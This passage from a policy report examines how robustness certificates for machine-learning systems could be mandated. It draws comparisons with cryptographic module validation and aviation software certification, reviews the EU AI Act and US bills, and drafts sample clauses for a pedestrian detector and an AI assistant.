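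The human researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, which matters for any standard that grades products by attacker effort. On the Common Criteria scale, an attack that takes several experts more than six months scores at least 27 points, which is beyond the highest grade. If AI lets one person who is proficient but not an expert do the same work in a week, the score can fall to 4. If a rule used such a scale for AI products, evaluators would have to rescore old attacks whenever attack tools improved.

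The second event concerned cryptography already in use. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some deployed systems but posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

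Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the government's wording that the problem is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much web traffic. This inference is informed but unconfirmed. Whichever algorithm is affected, a validated module can implement it perfectly and still be vulnerable, because the laboratory never tested the assumption that failed.

NIST's response shows how quickly a regulator may have to revise its rules. In October 2026, NIST published a timetable for retiring older algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan set federal milestones of 2030 and 2031 and disallowed the old algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). About five weeks later, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively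 accelerate" the change. It also promised a faster timetable soon, as Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

Validation is now delaying the move to post-quantum cryptography. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 module records under FIPS 140-3 cover either of the two main post-quantum algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released both in April 2025, but its validation came about 19 months later. An organisation that must migrate by a deadline using only validated products can therefore have no permitted way to do so.

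A robustness mandate would need an emergency procedure for the same situation. It could let an operator install an uncertified repair for a limited time while the developer recertifies the product. AI developers would still be in a weaker position than cryptographers, who had standardised a replacement before the old algorithms failed. No comparable replacement exists for a vision-language model whose defence stops working.

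### Aviation software

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate for the aircraft but not for its software. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps and sensors from experience, but software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate. The main software standard, DO-178C, therefore requires evidence of careful development rather than a measured failure rate. It assigns each program a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could cause, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Proposals that apply the one-in-a-billion target to neural networks, such as RoMA, would require a measurement that aviation regulators do not require for software.

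At level A, the developer must trace every requirement to code and all code back to requirements, and people other than the programmers must do much of the checking. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's result. These measures reveal little about a neural network. The network performs the same multiplications on every image, so one test can execute nearly every line of the program, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

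Levy and Perl report that investigators have not attributed any commercial crash to a failure in software developed and certified under this standard. The record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after faulty readings from one sensor caused a flight-control function to push the nose down. The code met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, so proving that the code met them would not have prevented the crashes.

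DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests and reviews with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and developers must justify its assumptions and still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus has used formal tools this way on the software of its A380. RoMA's estimates and randomized smoothing would not meet the soundness requirement, since both can be wrong by chance. Bound propagation could meet it, but only with a tool that accounts for rounding on the aircraft's own computer.

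### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with exact search were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the right advice for every situation in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes, so it would fit on small onboard computers. There is one network for each combination of five previous manoeuvres and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

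Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these prototype networks. Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second.

| Situation and property | Input ranges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Distance at least 55,948; own speed at least 1,145; intruder's speed at most 60 | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, 4 timeouts |
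| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Same | Proved for 1 of 36 networks, counterexamples in 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead; nearly head-on; speeds at least 980 and 960 | Proved for all 42 networks |
| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead; same heading; own speed at least 1,000, intruder's 700 to 800 | Proved for all 42 networks |
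| Six further properties, each for one network | Various | 4 proved, 1 counterexample, 1 timeout |

These ranges cover little of what the networks might encounter. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, any direction and heading, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The range for the approaching intruder is about one 40-millionth of that space. Within that range, the horizontal gap closes in less than a second, so advising "clear of conflict" would be a gross error. The proof rules out that error but does not show that the network chooses the right turn.

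Each check also covers only one advisory, while whether two aircraft avoid a collision depends on a series of advisories, how the aircraft respond, and how accurate the sensors are. The proofs would therefore be one piece of evidence in an aviation approval, alongside simulations and flight tests. They were possible because ACAS Xu has five numerical inputs with a clear physical meaning. A system that reads road signs takes thousands of pixel values as input, and no inequality separates the images that contain a stop sign from those that don't.

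### EASA's approach to learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drafted an alternative to tracing code back to requirements. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, but excludes models that keep learning in service. The developer first defines the operating conditions, such as the weather, runways and camera angles in which a landing aid must work. The developer then has to show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and that the model's outputs remain stable under small changes and in adverse conditions. After converting the model for the onboard computer, the developer verifies it again, which addresses differences between the trained and converted models like those that quantization creates.

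The guidance treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. In a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA studied their use on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Levy and Perl, the European aviation standards body EUROCAE also has a working group on certifying neural networks.

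EASA's method could work for many narrow products outside aviation. A carmaker could define the distances, lighting and sign designs that its road-sign reader is meant to handle, and a certificate of robustness to small pixel changes would then count as evidence of stability within those conditions. Labelled data would partly replace the written requirements used in DO-178C, because people can label a stop sign even though they cannot define one in pixels.

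### Certification without a specification

These schemes all depend on someone being able to recognise correct behaviour. An approved encryption algorithm has one correct output for each key and message, so a laboratory can compare the module's output with a published answer. For ACAS Xu, the original table serves as the reference. A general-purpose assistant has no such reference. Its developer can publish rules about what it should refuse, but competent people will disagree about borderline answers.

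An assistant's developer could still write a useful security target by leaving out claims that nobody can test. The target for an office assistant might state that the software never sends a file to an address outside the company without the user's approval. It would list the tools the assistant can use, assume that employees' own accounts are secure, and specify how much effort the attacker makes in the penetration tests. Evaluators could examine the software that enforces this rule much as they examine a key-storage chip. If the rule did not depend on the model, the developer could change the model without a full new evaluation. The certificate would not cover the accuracy of the assistant's summary of the file.

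## What the law asks for now and where a mandate would fit

The EU already requires some AI systems to withstand adversarial examples, but it doesn't specify what evidence developers must provide. The main US bills cover only the most advanced models and rely on audits and tests. Requiring robustness certificates would be new in both places, though the EU could encourage them through a technical standard without changing the law.

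### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two groups of these systems. The first is products and safety components that existing product laws cover, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The second is systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

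Developers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's lifecycle. The duty takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive areas and on August 2, 2028 for the product group. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, largely because the supporting standards were late. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025.

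The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how a system behaves. It requires technical measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

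Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act uses these terms differently from researchers. It covers adversarial robustness mostly under cybersecurity, and its "robustness" concerns unintentional causes such as noise or a change in the patient population. A statistical bound on random failures is therefore evidence for paragraph 4, while robustness certificates and red-team results are evidence for paragraph 5.

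The Act doesn't require complete protection from attacks. Nolte and colleagues argue that the word "appropriate" reflects the fact that complex models cannot resist every attack, and that the Act allows some residual risk. They also read the duty on attacks as slightly weaker than the duty on accidents, because a developer has less control over attackers. On this reading, a developer could comply without a certificate.

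That could change for some products, because the appropriate level of robustness depends partly on the state of the art. If certified classifiers became normal for a certain kind of medical scanner, a manufacturer would find it harder to defend using an uncertified one. But the same article requires appropriate accuracy, so a manufacturer could reject a certified model that made many more mistakes on ordinary scans.

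Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the robustness and cybersecurity levels for which the developer tested the system. But neither article names a measure of robustness, so a hospital could receive a robustness figure without learning the classifier's certified accuracy. Requiring the instructions to include certified accuracy would be a much smaller step than setting a minimum for it.

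The choice of robustness measure can change which model looks better. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on altered ones. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% when inputs are altered, and another's falls from 60% to 58%. The second model looks more robust by this measure, although the first is more accurate on both kinds of input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is not a difference between two accuracies.

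### Certificates that the Act accepts as evidence

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Under Article 42 of the Act, a product certificate issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, such as one from the EUCC scheme, can help at this stage. This kind of certificate is not a mathematical guarantee. According to Nolte and colleagues, a system with a product certificate counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them.

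A manufacturer could use an EUCC certificate as evidence about adversarial examples only if the security target covered them. A mathematical certificate could also support the manufacturer's case, but neither Article 15 nor Article 42 requires one.

Developers can also comply by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that creates a legal presumption of compliance. These standards are voluntary, so a developer may show in another way that its product meets the Act. A standard that required robustness certificates would give developers a strong incentive to obtain them, but legislators would have to change the Act or a product law to make the certificates compulsory.

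The standards have taken longer than planned. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 30, 2025. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues reported that the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and that others were still in development. The technical report is an overview of ways to assess neural networks. It is probably too general to create a presumption of compliance, because *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that documents containing only guidance cannot create one.

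The second part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is the closest existing standard to a certification rule. Published in 2023, it describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks, but it does not require anyone to produce a proof. Tamponi and colleagues expect a third part to add tests and metrics, but doubt that one more document can cover every kind of system.

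The Joint Research Centre thinks the European standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and should instead set criteria for choosing the measures and test conditions. For cybersecurity, it favours objectives for the whole system, especially where defences for the model itself cannot be fully effective. This resembles the argument for guarantees about the surrounding software.

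The brief does allow extra requirements for particular types of system, such as those that process images. Tamponi and colleagues similarly propose general standards that define shared principles and more specific ones that identify the risks and tests for each field. They also propose a public repository of current methods and benchmarks, so that developers could suggest better ones without waiting for a new standard. A certificate requirement would fit best in a specific standard, such as one for classifiers of medical scans. That standard could specify the norm and radius, and the repository could list acceptable certifiers.

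Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, so if the requirement were put in a standard, patients or outside researchers might be unable to read the rule a product had met. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the pass mark and the test results separately.

### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Nolte and colleagues explain that developers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. They found no equivalent requirement that the models withstand accidental disturbances. The testing and cybersecurity duties do not apply to developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk.

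It is unclear whether "adequate" protection is weaker than the "appropriate" protection required of high-risk systems. In English, "adequate" can suggest a bare minimum, which might suit a model with too many uses to analyse one by one. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms, so Nolte and colleagues think the two levels may be the same.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to meet these duties. It includes red-teaming among the methods for evaluating a model and calls for developers to use safeguards that withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. Tamponi and colleagues criticise both the Code and the Act for not specifying clearly enough what robustness means or how to assess it. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires a robustness certificate.

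The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can already be penalized for inadequate adversarial testing of an assistant's model, more than a year before Article 15 applies to any narrow product.

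Some products will fall under both sets of rules. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer has to meet Article 55 and the tool has to meet Article 15. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component as well as the whole system. The company building the tool may be unable to assess the model if it can only send prompts to it.

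### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It lists adversarial examples among common security concerns but sets no threshold for robustness against them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors.

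Three bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models, but they differ over evidence.

| Bill | Evidence before or during use | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Assessments of the developer's risk management, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations leading to government approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
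| SAFE AI Act | Tests against government safety standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Only an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act has been introduced, in July 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Under the July version, as described in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would publish a safety framework and be audited annually on whether they followed it. The largest would also hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records, to judge whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

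The July bill defines that level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary does not mention robustness certificates, which could contribute little to this judgement because they measure neither benefits nor the harm from an attack. A verifier could more easily use red-team results, which show what an attacker can get a model to do.

The SAFE AI Act leaves more room for a certificate requirement because the government would set the safety standards. A regulator could in principle demand a certificate for the filter that screens a model's inputs. The sponsors' announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, but not proofs. The bill is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues report that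 most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

Another Senate bill, from 2025, calls for a plan that recommends "certification procedures" informed by testing and evaluation data, according to the text on congress.wiki. Certification here means official approval based on tests, so a developer could obtain it without a mathematical proof.

These bills would do almost nothing for narrow products, for which certificates are most practical. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a small image classifier needs. It also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A pedestrian detector that caused one fatal crash would meet neither threshold.

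### A clause for a pedestrian detector

A mandate has to fix the guaranteed property, the inputs covered, the pass mark, the kind of evidence and the checker. A clause for a car's automatic braking system might read as follows, with brackets where the regulator still needs a figure:

1. When a region of the camera image shows a pedestrian, the detector must report one.
2. It must still do so after any change of up to one grey level to every colour value in a region of 224 × 224 pixels, or any change inside one square of 22 × 22 pixels. The test images must come from the roads, weather and lighting in which the car may use the system.
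3. At least [ ]% of regions with pedestrians must be both correctly classified and certified, and at least [ ]% in each listed group, such as children, wheelchair users and pedestrians at night. False alarms must not exceed [ ]% of regions without pedestrians.
4. The manufacturer must supply certificates from a sound method that accounts for the car's own hardware, together with the results of physical attacks.
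5. An accredited laboratory must repeat the certification with a verified certifier, and do so again whenever the weights or hardware change.

The property is easy to specify because people can label pedestrians. The limit on false alarms is essential because without it, a detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would pass with perfect certificates.

The covered inputs can be specified, but their limits are hard to justify. Someone who can alter single grey levels inside a car's computer could probably replace the whole image, so the first limit is mainly a minimum test of stability. The square is closer to a real attack, such as a printed patch on clothing, though a patch could be more than 22 pixels across when the pedestrian is near. Separate certificates for the two changes would also not cover an attack that combined them.

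Even the first limit, which corresponds to an l2 distance of 1.52, is demanding. With randomized smoothing at a noise level of σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.001, at most two of 10,000 votes could be for "no pedestrian" for certification to succeed at that distance.

A regulator would need trials of real detectors to set the pass mark. The closest result so far is COMMIT's certified detection of turning vehicles, but that was in simulation and covered a different kind of change. The regulator would also have to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 test regions for wheelchair users, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points at 99% confidence. To show a certified rate of 90% in that group, the detector would have to reach 94.8% in the test.

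The last two items can mostly be filled in today. Some certifiers account for rounding, although they may not suit a detector of this size, and governments already know how to accredit laboratories.

In the EU, a certificate requirement for cars would belong in vehicle-approval law. The AI Act leaves cars mainly to that law, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly, but future vehicle-approval rules must take Article 15's requirements into account. A medical classifier would be a better first test of a certificate requirement under the Act itself.

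### A clause for a general-purpose assistant

The same form leaves many more gaps when the product is an assistant:

1. The assistant must not give [harmful output].
2. This must hold for every text, image and sound within [distance] of [original input].
3. At least [ ]% of [test requests] must have a correct and certified response, and the assistant must not refuse more than [ ]% of harmless requests.
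4. The developer must supply a certificate for the complete assistant, including its built-in instructions.
5. An independent body with access to the weights and instructions must check it.

A regulator could narrow the first item to usable instructions for listed weapons. A person or an automated judge would still have to decide which answers are usable, and the guarantee would apply to the judge's verdict, as it did for LLaVA 1.6.

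Nobody can fill in the second item, because a request for weapons instructions has no original input from which to measure a distance. Without the second item, the certified share in the third is meaningless, and the fourth requires a certificate of an undefined property. The limit on refusing harmless requests can stay, because testers can measure it directly. The independent check can also stay, if the company grants access.

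A regulator could make the clause usable by requiring adversarial testing instead of a certificate and specifying how many expert hours and how much computing the testers must use. This would make the general duty in Article 55 measurable. The Code of Practice would be a good place for this requirement because it is easier to revise than the Act.

A certificate could still apply to one component, the filter that screens posts or uploaded images. A clause might require an "unsafe" label to stay the same when one token is appended to the text and the image is changed in any way with an l2 length of up to 1.5. Delattre and colleagues have certified changes of this kind for some hateful memes, so a regulator could specify the property, the inputs and the method. It would also have to set the voting rule and a limit on false alarms.
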